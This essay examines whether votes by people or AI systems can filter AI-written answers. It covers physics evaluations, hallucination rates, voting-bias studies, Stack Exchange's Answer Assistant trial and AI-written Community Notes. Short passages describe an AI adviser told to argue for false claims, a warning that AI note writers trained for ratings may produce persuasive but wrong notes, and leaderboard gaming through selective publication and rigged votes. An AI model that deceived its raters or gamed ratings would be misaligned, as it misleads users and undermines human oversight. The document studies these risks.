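AI systems have improved enormously since these studies. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave five AI agents 50 unpublished calculations from current research in theoretical physics. A typical calculation would take a world expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, and the weakest agent solved 21.

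The better agents' mistakes were also harder to spot. Two of the weaker agents used formulas for a five-dimensional spacetime in a problem about four dimensions, which an expert would notice. Opus 5.5 made subtler errors. In one problem, it took its starting values from a relevant published paper, although the question specified different ones. A reviewer who knew the paper might have found those values reassuring. These are only a few cases, but they fit the earlier concern that a more accurate AI may make errors that are harder for voters to catch.

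Many current models also guess when they don't know something. Artificial Analysis measures this by asking factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software, and allowing models to decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. At maximum effort, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 59% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 had the lowest rate, 4%. On an earlier version of the test, the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

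These percentages cover only the questions the model did not answer correctly, so they are not overall error rates. Suppose two models each answer 75 out of 100 questions correctly. The first guesses on 59% of the other 25 and produces about 15 wrong answers. The second guesses on 4% of them and produces one. If a question site posts everything except refusals, 83% of the first model's posted answers are right before anyone votes, compared with 99% of the second's. Voters would need no expertise to recognise "I don't know", but the first model's 15 wrong answers may look just like its right ones.

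### Right answers marked wrong

As AI systems improve, a judge's disagreement with them becomes weaker evidence that they are wrong. In the physics test, Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers as incorrect. When they consulted the experts who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and the AI's answer was right each time.

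In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) found the same problem on a larger scale. They asked physicists to review answers that existing physics tests had scored as wrong. On three tests built from public exercises and exams, the physicists examined 152 failures by GPT-5.6 Sol and attributed only four to the model. The rest came from faulty questions or reference solutions, or from graders that failed to recognise a right answer. In one case, an automatic grader gave the model no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6), although this equals the reference solution, √6P/18.

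Not all of the other 148 were right answers, because a question that omits necessary information may have no right answer. The reviewers also checked only questions where the graders had marked every attempt wrong, so they could not find wrong answers that the graders had accepted. A human voter would probably not make the mistake about the rope, but could easily reject a correct program because it looks nothing like the accepted answer.

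Even very good voters can reject more right answers than wrong ones. Suppose an AI system is right 98% of the time, and voters approve 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, they reject 19 of the 20 wrong ones but also 49 of the 980 right ones, so 72% of the rejected answers are right. Voting still raises precision from 98% to 99.9%, which may justify losing those 49 right answers if a wrong answer could injure someone. Such a site has good reason to recheck rejected answers before deleting them.

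### Debates, checklists and citations

Several teams have tested ways to help people judge claims they know little about. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited 507 people online and divided them among five conditions. The questions covered unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules). Each participant chose between a true statement and a false one, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

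In one condition, a single AI adviser argued for one of the two statements, and participants could question it. The researchers had it defend the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. Participants were right 51% of the time beforehand and 49% afterwards. If the adviser was right about half the time, participants sided with it almost equally often whether it was right or wrong. In the filter model, a and b would then be nearly the same, and no number of such voters could separate right answers from wrong ones. But the test was harsher than ordinary voting because the researchers told the adviser to persuade people even when it was wrong.

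In another condition, two copies of the model argued for opposite sides, with three short turns each. Participants' accuracy rose from 41% to 58%, so the debate gave them some ability to tell the true statement from the false one.

Carro and colleagues also combined participants' judgements into group votes. The groups' accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When more confident people's votes counted for more, it rose from 46% to 65%. Most of this gain came from reading the debate. Individual participants in the same data were already right 61% of the time after reading it, so pooling their votes added only a few points. Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63% before the discussion and 62% after.

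Participants' confidence was a moderately good guide to whether they were right. Those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they supplied only 28% of the judgements. A site could ask voters how sure they are and ignore the unsure ones, but it would then need several times as many voters.

Debate was less dependable when other AI models judged the answers. It raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90% but cut that of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72% to 48%. A platform that lets AI systems vote can't assume that an aid designed for people will also help AI voters. Aids may also become less effective as the AI under review improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that tested oversight in four games, in which every method succeeded less often as the overseen system became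 stronger.

Pointing reviewers to the relevant evidence may help more than general advice. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that gave citations to people reviewing requests for default judgments, which courts issue against parties who fail to respond to a claim. In 204 paired comparisons, the assistant raised average accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and saved time. Correct rejections rose by 33 points for one class of major errors, and correct acceptances rose by 13 points for a class of minor errors. The result shows that an aid can reduce both false acceptances and false rejections, although the reviewers were checking court filings, not AI answers.

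In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts evaluated AI answers to scholarly questions, first unaided and then with a list of common error types. The list did not noticeably increase the number of incorrect answers they recognised, probably because they had already found many without it. Less expert voters might benefit more from such a list, but they would still have to find the evidence themselves.

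### From the laboratory to a live site

Researchers decide how many of the answers in an experiment are wrong. In the Purdue study, ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions, and participants knew they were looking for faults. Someone voting on answers from an AI that errs once in 50 times may see dozens of right answers in a row and stop checking. Voters on a modern site could therefore miss wrong answers more often than the 39% rate in the study, even if they are just as capable as its participants.

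Researchers also recruit the judges in their experiments, whereas voters on a website can skip unfamiliar subjects. Xu and colleagues told participants to skip questions they didn't know enough about, and participants left 17% of the questionnaires unanswered for that reason. A website can ask voters to do the same but can't be sure they will.

Another advantage of a live site is that one person's discovery can reach everyone else. Suppose five people judge a wrong answer independently and each has a 39% chance of missing the error. A majority will approve the answer 30% of the time, but at least one of the five will notice the error 99% of the time. That person can post a comment or a failing test, and earlier voters can reconsider. Experiments that collect private ratings do not capture this effect, or that of a programmer who returns a week later because the code has failed in use. Such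 warnings help only if people act on them, and the developers in the Docker and Razer episode did not.

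## What up-votes measure besides correctness

BornCity's *Docker for Windows collides with Razer Synapse driver tool* (2020), which retells a Twitter thread, traces the clash between Docker and Razer's driver manager to a faulty answer posted in 2009. A user asked how a program could look up its own unique identifier, and 12 minutes later another user posted code that returned the wrong one. A comment pointed out the mistake 13 months later. The answer's author tried to correct it about three years after that but couldn't delete the answer because the asker had accepted it, and programmers kept copying the faulty code.

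Docker's *Release notes for previous versions* list an April 2018 fix for a startup failure caused by incompatibility with programs "like Razer Synapse 3". The notes confirm the incompatibility but not where the code came from. The Twitter thread is the main evidence for that.

The mistake was easy to miss even for someone who ran the code. Docker and Razer used the code to stop a second copy of their programs from running. A programmer who tested this by starting the program twice would have seen the second copy shut down, as intended. The mistake appeared only when another product on the same computer used the same code.

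A GitHub user, chrisoldwood (2020), published a short program that shows the wrong and right identifiers side by side. Developers choose their program's identifier, so a simple test could have compared it with the code's output, but few people who try out an answer would think to do this. An up-vote from someone who has only tried out the answer shows that the code worked once, in one setting. Other up-votes have even less to do with the code, because voters also respond to earlier votes and to an answer's appearance and place on the page.

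### The effect of one early vote

Good contributions tend to get up-votes early and late, so a run of up-votes doesn't show whether voters copied one another. In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) avoided this problem by randomly giving some comments on a news site a false first vote. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News. Of these, 4,049 got a false up-vote and 1,942 a false down-vote, according to a news report carried by Observatório da Imprensa. The researchers left the rest alone for comparison.

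The first person to read a comment with a false up-vote was 32% more likely to up-vote it. This is a relative increase, so if 5 readers in 100 would normally up-vote a comment, between 6 and 7 would do so after the false vote. The effect accumulated, and these comments ended with scores 25% higher on average.

False down-votes had no such lasting effect. They attracted some further down-votes, but other readers responded with up-votes that cancelled them out. Duncan Watts, a researcher on social influence who was not part of the team, suggested to MIT News that users of this site might have been inclined to approve of comments.

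Taylor (2013) considers, in a blog post about the experiment titled *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, whether the false votes changed people's opinions or only attracted voters who were already favourable. The false votes did lead more people to vote, but the team found little sign that they attracted a different kind of person. The same groups of users also cast a different proportion of up-votes, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

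Users followed the false up-votes on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about information technology, economics or general news. The information technology result is mildly reassuring for programming sites, but the 4,049 up-voted comments covered at least seven topics, an average of fewer than 600 each, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect in any one of them.

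Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit and found a different pattern. Every two minutes, a program picked a new post and up-voted it, down-voted it or did nothing, and a second program did the same for comments. After four days, the researchers recorded the scores and subtracted their own votes.

| Experiment | Effect of a random up-vote on the final score | Effect of a random down-vote |
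|---|---|---|
| Muchnik and colleagues, comments | +25% | No lasting effect |
| Glenski and Weninger, posts | +11% | −5% |
| Glenski and Weninger, comments | No significant increase | −37% |

The average scores depend heavily on a few very popular items, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Down-votes may have worked differently because the two sites arranged comments differently. Glenski and Weninger note that the site in the earlier experiment ordered comments by time, whereas Reddit ranks them by score and shows only the top 200 by default. A down-vote on Reddit can push a comment to where few readers will see it, which leaves few who could correct the vote.

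Stack Overflow also sorts answers by score, so the Reddit result is probably the better guide to what a first down-vote would do to a correct AI answer. An early up-vote can also get a wrong answer published. If a site publishes answers that reach a score of 5, and a wrong answer would have ended with 4, a 25% boost would raise it to 5.

### Position on the page

A change to Stack Exchange's software let researchers measure the effect of position separately. Until August 2009, the network listed answers with equal scores from oldest to newest; after that, it listed them in random order. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman, 2019) compared votes on pairs of tied answers before and after the change, using about 3 million votes from Stack Overflow.

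When the older of two answers always came first, voters were up to 30% more likely to choose it than when the order was random. The effect was largest on pages with many answers. With 15 answers visible, the older answer got about 45% of the votes when it came first and 35% under random order. Since random order puts it first half the time, it must have got about 25% when it came second, so moving up one place nearly doubled its share.

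Burghardt and colleagues also paid online workers to pick the most correct of two or eight answers to questions about English. Some workers saw a random number beside each answer, which they believed was a score from earlier voters, and the page sorted the answers by these numbers. When there were eight answers, workers chose one of the top four 68% of the time. Once the researchers accounted for the answers' positions, the numbers had no significant effect on which answers workers chose.

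Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019), in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method, instrumental variables. This method uses a variable that changes, for example, an answer's position but is assumed to affect its votes in no other way, which data can't fully confirm. On Stack Exchange data, they found that ordinary regression overstated the influence of early votes by a factor of about two and understated that of position by a factor of up to 1.9.

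If both studies are right, a site that hides scores but still sorts by them would keep much of the bias. Burghardt and colleagues suggest hiding the scores of new answers and showing them in a different random order to each user. When they averaged over positions in their experiment, workers tended to favour the same answers whether the page had two or eight. The workers were therefore responding consistently to something in the text, though it may not have been correctness.

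An answer's votes also depend on its author's standing. Dev and colleagues estimate that ordinary regression understates the effect of a gold badge, one of the site's awards for contributors, by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2. They also found that badges influenced voters more than reputation scores did. An official AI account that answered thousands of questions could collect many badges, which might then win votes for its wrong answers as well as its right ones.

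### Correcting the votes afterwards

Sites that already have years of votes can't go back and randomise the order. Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, try to remove the biases statistically. They model the chance that the next vote on an answer is positive as

σ(q + λR + νL + β / (1 + D))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. R is the share of earlier votes that were positive, L is the answer's relative length and D is its place on the page, with 1 at the top. The number q stands for quality. The model estimates q for each answer, along with λ, ν and β, from the order in which the votes arrived.

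Suppose an answer has q = 0 and average length, so that L = 0, and λ and β are both 1. If it is at the top of the page and 90% of its earlier votes are positive, the next vote has an 80% chance of being positive. If the same answer is in fourth place with evenly divided votes, the chance is 67%. Judged by a raw count of votes, the answer would seem better in the first situation, but its q is the same in both.

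Liu and colleagues report that ranking answers by q agreed better with quality ratings from the AI model GPT-4o than Stack Exchange's own ranking did, but GPT-4o's ratings can also be wrong. More fundamentally, q includes whatever in the text persuades voters, so a wrong but convincing answer will have a high q even if the model that estimates q perfectly removes the effects of position and earlier votes.

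### Helpful-looking code

For *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow Posts*, Figl, Kirchner and colleagues (2025) had 91 people rate answers on a simulated Stack Overflow page. Each of three questions about the programming language Python had three answers, all with working code that gave the same or very similar results. The researchers varied the code comments, which are explanatory notes in the code that the computer ignores.

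On a seven-point scale of perceived helpfulness, novices gave code without comments an average of 4.07 and code with blocks of comments 5.60. People with at least two years of programming experience gave 4.39 and 5.48. The comments may well have made the code easier to learn from, which would justify the higher ratings, but they did not make it any more correct. An AI system can add fluent comments to every answer it writes, whether or not the answer is correct.

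Unlike in the earlier studies, neither an answer's position nor its score significantly affected the ratings. Figl and colleagues suggest that participants had only three answers to read, so they could study each one without relying on such cues. Participants had also agreed to rate every answer, whereas a visitor to the real site can stop at the first one that seems to work. The result therefore suggests that position bias is weaker when lists are short and readers are careful, which is consistent with the finding that it is strong on crowded pages.

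### Scores compared with checked quality

Several audits have compared the votes on Stack Overflow answers with an independent check of the code. In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019) classified 1,429 answers containing security-related code, 785 as secure and 644 as insecure. The insecure answers had an average score of 14, compared with 5 for the secure ones.

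Insecure answers also had more views, about 36,500 on average compared with 18,700 for secure ones. That accounts for part of the difference in score, but insecure answers still scored about 3.8 points per 10,000 views, compared with 2.7 for secure ones. This doesn't show that voters like insecure code, because older answers have had longer to collect votes and some may recommend methods that were acceptable at the time. Still, choosing between these answers by score would have given worse results than ignoring the score.

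*Are Code Examples on an Online Q&A Forum Reliable?* (Zhang, Upadhyaya and colleagues, 2018) looked for misuse of programming interfaces (the commands through which a program uses other software), such as opening a file and never closing it. The researchers compared 217,818 Stack Overflow posts with the usual patterns learned from more than 380,000 Java projects. They found possible misuse in 31% of the posts, and highly voted and accepted answers were not necessarily more reliable than others. Some of the flagged posts may be harmless, because they were flagged for departing from common practice.

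An answer can also be right when people vote for it and become wrong later, but the old up-votes still count towards its score. *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found that only about 20% of the obsolete answers it examined ever received an update. However, 58% of the obsolete answers were probably already out of date when posted.

In these audits, a higher score was at best weak evidence of better code, and higher scores went with less secure code. All three audits looked for faults that a quick trial often misses. A login page that stores passwords insecurely still lets users log in, so many people could try the code, find that it works and up-vote it in good faith. The audits don't show how well votes identify code that crashes immediately.

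### Votes between AI answers

On LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, people vote on AI answers directly. A user enters a request, sees answers from two unnamed AI models and picks the better one. The site converts these votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength s. The chance that voters prefer A's answer to B's is

1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

The models' strengths are the values that best fit all the votes, so beating a strong opponent counts for more than beating a weak one. These values measure how often people prefer a model's answers, whatever the reason.

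Length is one such reason. In *Does Style Matter?*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), members of the team behind the site, added terms to the model for differences in length and in the use of headings, lists and bold type. If A's answer is longer by x, the exponent becomes −(s_A − s_B + cx), and fitting the model to the votes gives c along with the strengths. Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of about 0.25. At that value, if one of two equally strong models wrote answers one unit longer on the researchers' scale, it would win the vote 56 to 44. After the correction, some small models that wrote long answers, such as GPT-4o mini, fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

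Correcting for length can go too far, because some answers need to be longer. If stronger models tend to include necessary detail, the correction may count part of their advantage as an effect of length. It also doesn't measure whether the winning answer was true.

Tone can also win votes. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, on LMArena, and it took second place. Its answers were chatty and full of emoji. The public version ranked far lower once LMArena added it. LMArena has since tested a correction for emoji and positive tone, similar to its correction for length.

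Developers can also gain an advantage by choosing which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 variants on the site before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good and each score had a typical random error of 8 points, the highest score would still be about 16 points too high on average. A question site would face the same problem if an AI company submitted many versions of its answer-writing system and publicised only the one with the most votes.

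In simulations based on about 1.7 million past votes, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found that a few hundred rigged votes could raise an AI model's rank. Their *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* shows that even votes on contests between other AI models can help the one a cheater favours, because the Bradley–Terry model links the strengths of all the competitors.

### Where votes do follow quality

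According to *Using digital traces to analyze software work* (2025), greater expertise in the relevant skill had a large positive effect on a Stack Overflow answer's up-votes and on its chance of ranking first, if the author posted it within 24 hours of the question. For later answers, which the paper uses as a placebo test, expertise had no significant effect in three of four statistical models. Experts' badges could explain part of the early effect, but at least some of it probably comes from better answers.

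Much of what voters reward on technical sites can also be put into words. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, trained AI models to predict 317 million human judgements, including votes on programming and mathematics answers. They compared a model that read the full text with one that saw only the text's scores on explicit criteria. In code and mathematics, the criteria generally captured at least 85% of the predictable preference, although the gap between the two models reached 28% on some coding tasks. Community votes were harder to explain this way than choices by editors or prize juries, and the gap tended to grow with the number of people judging. An explicit criterion need not be about correctness, since "explains every step" would also count.

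Votes are probably most reliable where a wrong answer fails visibly when someone tries it. The evidence is indirect, mainly that the audits found hidden faults, whereas in ordinary experience a command that produces an error message soon draws complaints.

Having many voters helps less than one might expect. Dev and colleagues cite a study in which Reddit users overlooked 52% of the most popular links the first time someone submitted them, so good material often fails for lack of early attention. More voters would reduce this problem. But in another study they cite, people compared 400 pairs of images without seeing any scores, and Reddit scores predicted their choices poorly. The thousands of people who voted on Reddit had seen one another's votes.

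The evidence on expert audiences is suggestive at best. In a study of 120 Stack Exchange communities, Liu and colleagues found that voters on mathematical sites tended to agree with the existing majority but were less swayed by what was currently popular. The researchers attribute this to mathematics being exact and provable. Voters may agree with the majority because they independently recognise a valid proof, or because they defer to whoever voted first. Vote records alone can't distinguish these explanations, but a site could do so by asking a few mathematicians to check a sample of answers with the scores hidden.

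## Stack Exchange's trial of AI answers approved by users

Between December 2024 and April 2025, Stack Exchange ran a trial called Answer Assistant, which closely resembled the 2022 proposal. An AI system wrote answers to questions on a few of the network's sites, and users decided which answers to publish. The trial began two years after the network's largest site banned AI answers, and the reasons for that ban help explain the trial's design and how users received it.

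### The ban

Stack Overflow's moderators announced the ban on 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release. The moderators who were on the site that weekend made the decision. They called the ban temporary because they didn't think they had the right to impose a permanent one, but it stayed in force. The announcement has a score of more than 5,000.

In the announcement, the Stack Overflow moderators wrote that ChatGPT's answers were too often wrong, usually looked plausible and took almost no effort to produce. People had posted thousands of them, and many posters were unable or unwilling to check them first. An expert often had to read an answer carefully to find the fault, and the volunteers who maintain the site's quality couldn't keep up. One user pointed out that an AI answer takes seconds to generate and minutes to check, and proposed limiting how often people could post. The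 company soon raised the wait between answers from three minutes to 30 for users with fewer than 125 reputation points.

The company let the other sites in its network set their own rules. It later offered them a choice of two reminders to display above the answer box. According to Stack Overflow, one tells users that the site does not allow AI answers and the other that they must cite the AI. Web Applications, a site about online services, accepted AI answers if the poster credited the AI and a person had checked the text. Some sites could therefore host a trial while the ban continued on Stack Overflow.

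Relations between the company and its moderators were already poor. In June 2023 many moderators went on strike because the company had told them to stop removing most suspected AI content. The two sides reached an agreement that August, but critics of Answer Assistant were still bringing up the dispute more than a year later.

### How Answer Assistant worked

Each site chose which questions were eligible, for instance by their age or by whether they already had an answer. The AI system then wrote an answer visible only to moderators and users with at least 50 reputation points. It appeared in a distinctive format, with a warning that it might be incorrect and needed checking. These users could edit the answer and vote on it, and the site published it under the name "Answer Bot" once enough of them had verified it and its score was positive. Stack Overflow did not say in its announcement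 how many verifications were needed, or whether votes cast before an edit still counted.

This design removed some of the causes of the 2022 flood of AI answers. The AI answers were credited to Answer Bot, so nobody could earn reputation by posting them, and unchecked text was hidden from the public. But volunteers still had to do the checking, and each answer took as much work to check as before.

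A positive score amounts to a simple majority. As the theory showed, this works only if voters approve fewer than half of the wrong answers. Several users doubted that they would, because Stack Overflow has a long-standing problem with "robo-reviewers", who approve whatever they are shown. If careful voters approve 40% of wrong answers and just over one voter in six is a robo-reviewer, the overall approval rate rises above 50%, and a site that collects enough votes will publish nearly all the wrong answers.

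The company's main aims were to reduce the number of unanswered questions and to get more people involved. It also planned to monitor answer quality and abuse. The number of unanswered questions is a poor test of a vote filter, because it also falls when a wrong answer passes the filter.

### From accidental exposure to closure

The company consulted moderators well before the trial. On 11 September 2024 it offered moderators $20 each to learn about the idea and comment on it, according to a moderator quoted in Stack Exchange's *Timeline for What is "Answer Bot" and what is it doing?* Another moderator said they knew a good deal about the design, but not when the tests would start or on which sites.

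Other users discovered the trial by accident on 5 December 2024, when someone noticed Answer Bot on the home page of Web Applications and asked on Meta Stack Exchange what it was. Four days later a staff member explained that the company had meant to show a brief test only to the site's moderators. Stack Exchange had little experience with posts that only some users can see, and parts of the test had become visible to everyone. The staff member's reply ended with a score of −53.

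On 17 December the company started the test on three more sites: User Experience, Arts and Crafts, and Raspberry Pi, which covers a small, cheap computer popular with hobbyists. Testing on Web Applications had stopped by then. The company announced the trial publicly in February 2025, and DevClass reported that the response on Meta Stack Exchange was largely negative.

The trial ended within three months. A notice of 29 April on Raspberry Pi's discussion site, listed in Stack Exchange's *Questions tagged [discussion]*, announced that the experiment had concluded. In a farewell post on the same site, a user gave two reasons for leaving, the "chilly reception" of the AI bot and a change in their personal life. Stack Exchange later changed its description of the trial to the past tense but added no results.

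### What participants thought of the answers

The most detailed account comes from a Web Applications moderator who took part and published an assessment in early February 2025. The moderator found the answers long, repetitive and poorly suited to the site, and judged most of them mediocre, a few very bad and almost none good. Reviewing and editing them took a lot of effort even on familiar subjects, and more on unfamiliar ones. The moderator doubted that many users could and would do this work, and expected a steady supply of such answers to discourage experts from writing their own.

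The moderator was not reflexively opposed to AI, having been optimistic about the trial at the start and praised the staff for welcoming criticism. But this is still one person's judgement. The moderator knew that AI had written the answers and gave no count of how many were right.

A staff member told the moderator that the feature would probably not become a permanent part of the site, at least without a massive overhaul. A few days later, the same person was fairly confident that the company would not extend it to more sites in its existing form. Another staff member agreed that the answers were too wordy, and said the team had already revised the AI's instructions in response to feedback from moderators.

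Another participant in the early testing disagreed, writing that the AI gave reasonable answers more than half the time. The two accounts may be compatible, because if 55% of the answers were reasonable, for example, a reviewer would still have had to find and reject the other 45%, and even a reasonable answer can be tediously long.

A user also found some of the early drafts and posted them on Meta Stack Exchange. Commenters complained that the drafts cited no sources and that some were little more than long lists of things to try. Such a list is hard to vote on. If it suggests ten remedies and the eighth works, one voter may approve it for containing the solution, while another rejects it for the seven failures before it.

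One question that received an AI answer on Web Applications was about hacked commissions from TikTok's programme for paying video creators. Nobody but the asker and TikTok could see what had happened to the account, so a reviewer could judge only whether the advice sounded sensible.

### Whether checking is cheaper than writing

Critics mainly objected that anyone able to verify an AI answer could have written the answer themselves. Some defenders replied that reviewing an answer usually takes less time than writing it, and that some people can recognise a solution they could not have produced. One supporter saw no point in spending human time on a draft that an AI could supply.

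How much time checking saves depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose an expert needs 30 minutes to write an answer. If the AI is right 40% of the time, its drafts save an average of 12 minutes per question, so checking saves time overall only if the reviewers together spend less than 12 minutes on each draft. With three reviewers, the limit is four minutes each. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the limit rises to nine minutes each.

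The Purdue study of ChatGPT's answers suggests how tight these limits are. Three checks as thorough as its 25-minute audits would take more than twice as long as writing the answer. Two-minute checks like those of its participants would easily save time, but the participants missed 39% of the wrong answers. A thorough check by a single expert would still save time if the AI were right more than 83% of the time. The comparison is slightly biased against AI answers because people also read and vote on human answers, though human answers don't have to wait for the votes.

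AI answers are easiest to check when a quick test is possible. Someone with a Raspberry Pi can type in a suggested command and see whether the screen turns on, without knowing why it works. One critic noted that explanations are harder to check because a false one can sound as plausible as a true one to anyone but an expert. Other answers take too long to test. A reviewer who doesn't already know whether a recommended paper-craft glue will turn yellow might have to wait years to find out. Two of the three sites in the main trial were about crafts and design, where quick tests are probably less common than in programming.

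The objection is more convincing about experts' willingness to check AI answers than about their ability. Some said they answered questions because they enjoyed teaching, and did not want to check a machine's work without pay. Experts also had less to gain from reviewing, because up-votes on their own answers earn them reputation, while the credit for an AI answer goes to Answer Bot, however much work reviewers put into it.

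The company hoped instead to turn people who only read the site into editors and reviewers, and it set the threshold at 50 points, which a user can earn with five up-votes. Many such users could not have written the answers themselves, so the objection doesn't apply to them, but they are also less likely to notice a subtle error. A higher threshold would bring in better judges, but more of them would rather write their own answers.

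Research on people who use AI to write answers gives some support to both sides. University of Florida's *Using AI tools empowers and burdens users in online Q&A communities* describes a study of Stack Overflow by Qiu and Guohou Shan, which found that AI tools led people to contribute more answers and more readable ones. The study also found that relying on the tools too heavily could reduce participation, because processing and refining the AI's text takes mental effort. These people chose to use AI and got credit for the answers, so reviewers without that choice or credit might tire of the work sooner.

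### What the trial did not measure

Stack Exchange does not appear to have published how many answers the AI wrote, or how many of them users approved or rejected. Staff also declined to circulate the private answers, partly to keep them from public web crawlers. As a result, outsiders can't calculate the approval rate or check whether the approved answers were right.

The approval rate alone would not have shown whether voting filtered out wrong answers. If users approved 40 of 100 answers, they may have approved 35 of 40 right answers and 5 of 60 wrong ones. The filter would then have worked well, and 88% of the published answers would have been right. But they may instead have approved 28 of 70 right answers and 12 of 30 wrong ones. In that case, 70% of the published answers would have been right, the same share as if the site had published everything.

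The choice of questions also put the AI at a disadvantage. According to its profile, Answer Bot looked at old, unanswered questions, which kept it from competing with human answerers. But some questions stay unanswered because they are vague, depend on details the asker left out, or have no known solution. Askers who left the site years ago also can't report whether an answer worked. If the AI is right less often on such questions, more of the published answers will be wrong, even if voters judge them just as well.

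The trial also used AI systems from late 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are far more capable. They would probably give fewer wrong answers to the same questions, and a better prompt could make the answers shorter. The moderator's verdict on quality is therefore weak evidence of how a new trial would go. The complaints about unpaid checking are likely to remain relevant for longer.

The trial also did not test the design on a large site. According to DevClass, Stack Overflow was receiving about 1,200 questions a day at the time, and Mathematics, the second busiest site, was receiving 155, so each trial site received fewer than 155. The company also picked sites whose moderators were willing to take part, so the trial probably met a warmer reception than it would have across the whole network.

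### AI Assist

The company's next AI product, AI Assist, did not include the approval vote. The company launched the chatbot at stackoverflow.ai as a beta in July 2025 and released it generally that December. An earlier tool had drawn only on the network's own answers and often returned irrelevant ones. According to Stack Overflow's *stackoverflow.ai* (2025), AI Assist would present community answers first and use an AI model to fill the gaps.

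Stack Overflow's *AI for Developers, by Developers* (2025) describes a system that searches the network for posts relevant to a user's question and summarises the best ones, with credit to their authors. An AI model that the company calls an "answer auditor" then checks whether the summary is complete and adds to it where necessary. If the search finds nothing relevant, the model answers from its own knowledge. Users do not vote on the new text in any of these steps before the person who asked sees it.

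Votes still matter indirectly, because people have already voted on many of the posts the system summarises. But the auditor is an AI model and may make the same mistakes as the text it checks. Answers that draw on no community content get the least human scrutiny, and they address much the same kind of question that Answer Assistant was meant for. Answer Assistant kept its answers to such questions hidden until several people had approved them, whereas AI Assist shows its answers to the asker at once.

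The company had practical reasons to drop the vote. By December 2025, more than 285,000 people had used AI Assist, and its heaviest users were sending up to 6,400 messages a day. At one answer per message and five votes per answer, reviewers would have to cast up to 32,000 votes a day, and users would have to wait for those votes mid-conversation.

Regular contributors disliked this product too. Commenting on Stack Overflow's report of the general release, one user noted that the summer's beta announcement was the 23rd lowest-scoring of more than 100,000 questions on Meta Stack Exchange. The company acted on some complaints. In September 2025 it made quotations, sources and citations clearer and more consistent, according to Stack Overflow (2025). This makes it easier to check an answer against the original post, where one exists.

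A wrong answer from AI Assist does less damage than one published by Answer Bot, because it appears in one person's conversation rather than on a public page that others will find for years. But if that person discovers the mistake, the next person who asks the same thing won't see a down-vote or comment warning them about it.

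## AI-written Community Notes judged by human raters

In July 2025, X began letting outside developers submit AI-written Community Notes, while still using votes from human raters to decide which notes all users see. AI Assist launched the same month without an approval vote. By May 2026, eight AI accounts were writing half of the notes shown to all users, according to the news site Indicator. X publishes the notes, the ratings and the scoring code, so outside researchers can study its vote filter in detail.

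### People and AI write, people rate

The month before, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) had described how such a system could work. Three of the nine authors worked on Community Notes at X. In their proposal, people and AI systems submit notes to a single pool, and only people rate them. They argue that the public trusts Community Notes because people rate the notes, regardless of who writes them. They say AI writers could respond faster and cover many more posts, while people would still be better at breaking news, niche subjects and posts whose meaning depends on how readers will interpret them.

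Li and colleagues also warned that an AI system built to earn high ratings may learn to write notes that are persuasive but wrong, which is the most serious risk for a vote filter. They expected this risk to grow as AI systems became able to assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim. They also worried that human writers would lose interest, that notes would converge on a bland, inoffensive style, and that raters would be overwhelmed. To help raters, they suggested having one AI system attack a note while another defends it, similar to the debates that Carro and colleagues later tested.

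The first AI note writer began work in September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who are members of the team that runs the programme, describe its rules in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. A new AI writer must first submit 50 trial notes, which automated validators screen before any rater sees the writer's work. At least 95% of the notes must have working links, and at least 98% must be free of abuse. A third validator predicts whether raters will find a note helpful, based on whether it addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. Raters must judge whether a note is true, because none of the three validators checks this.

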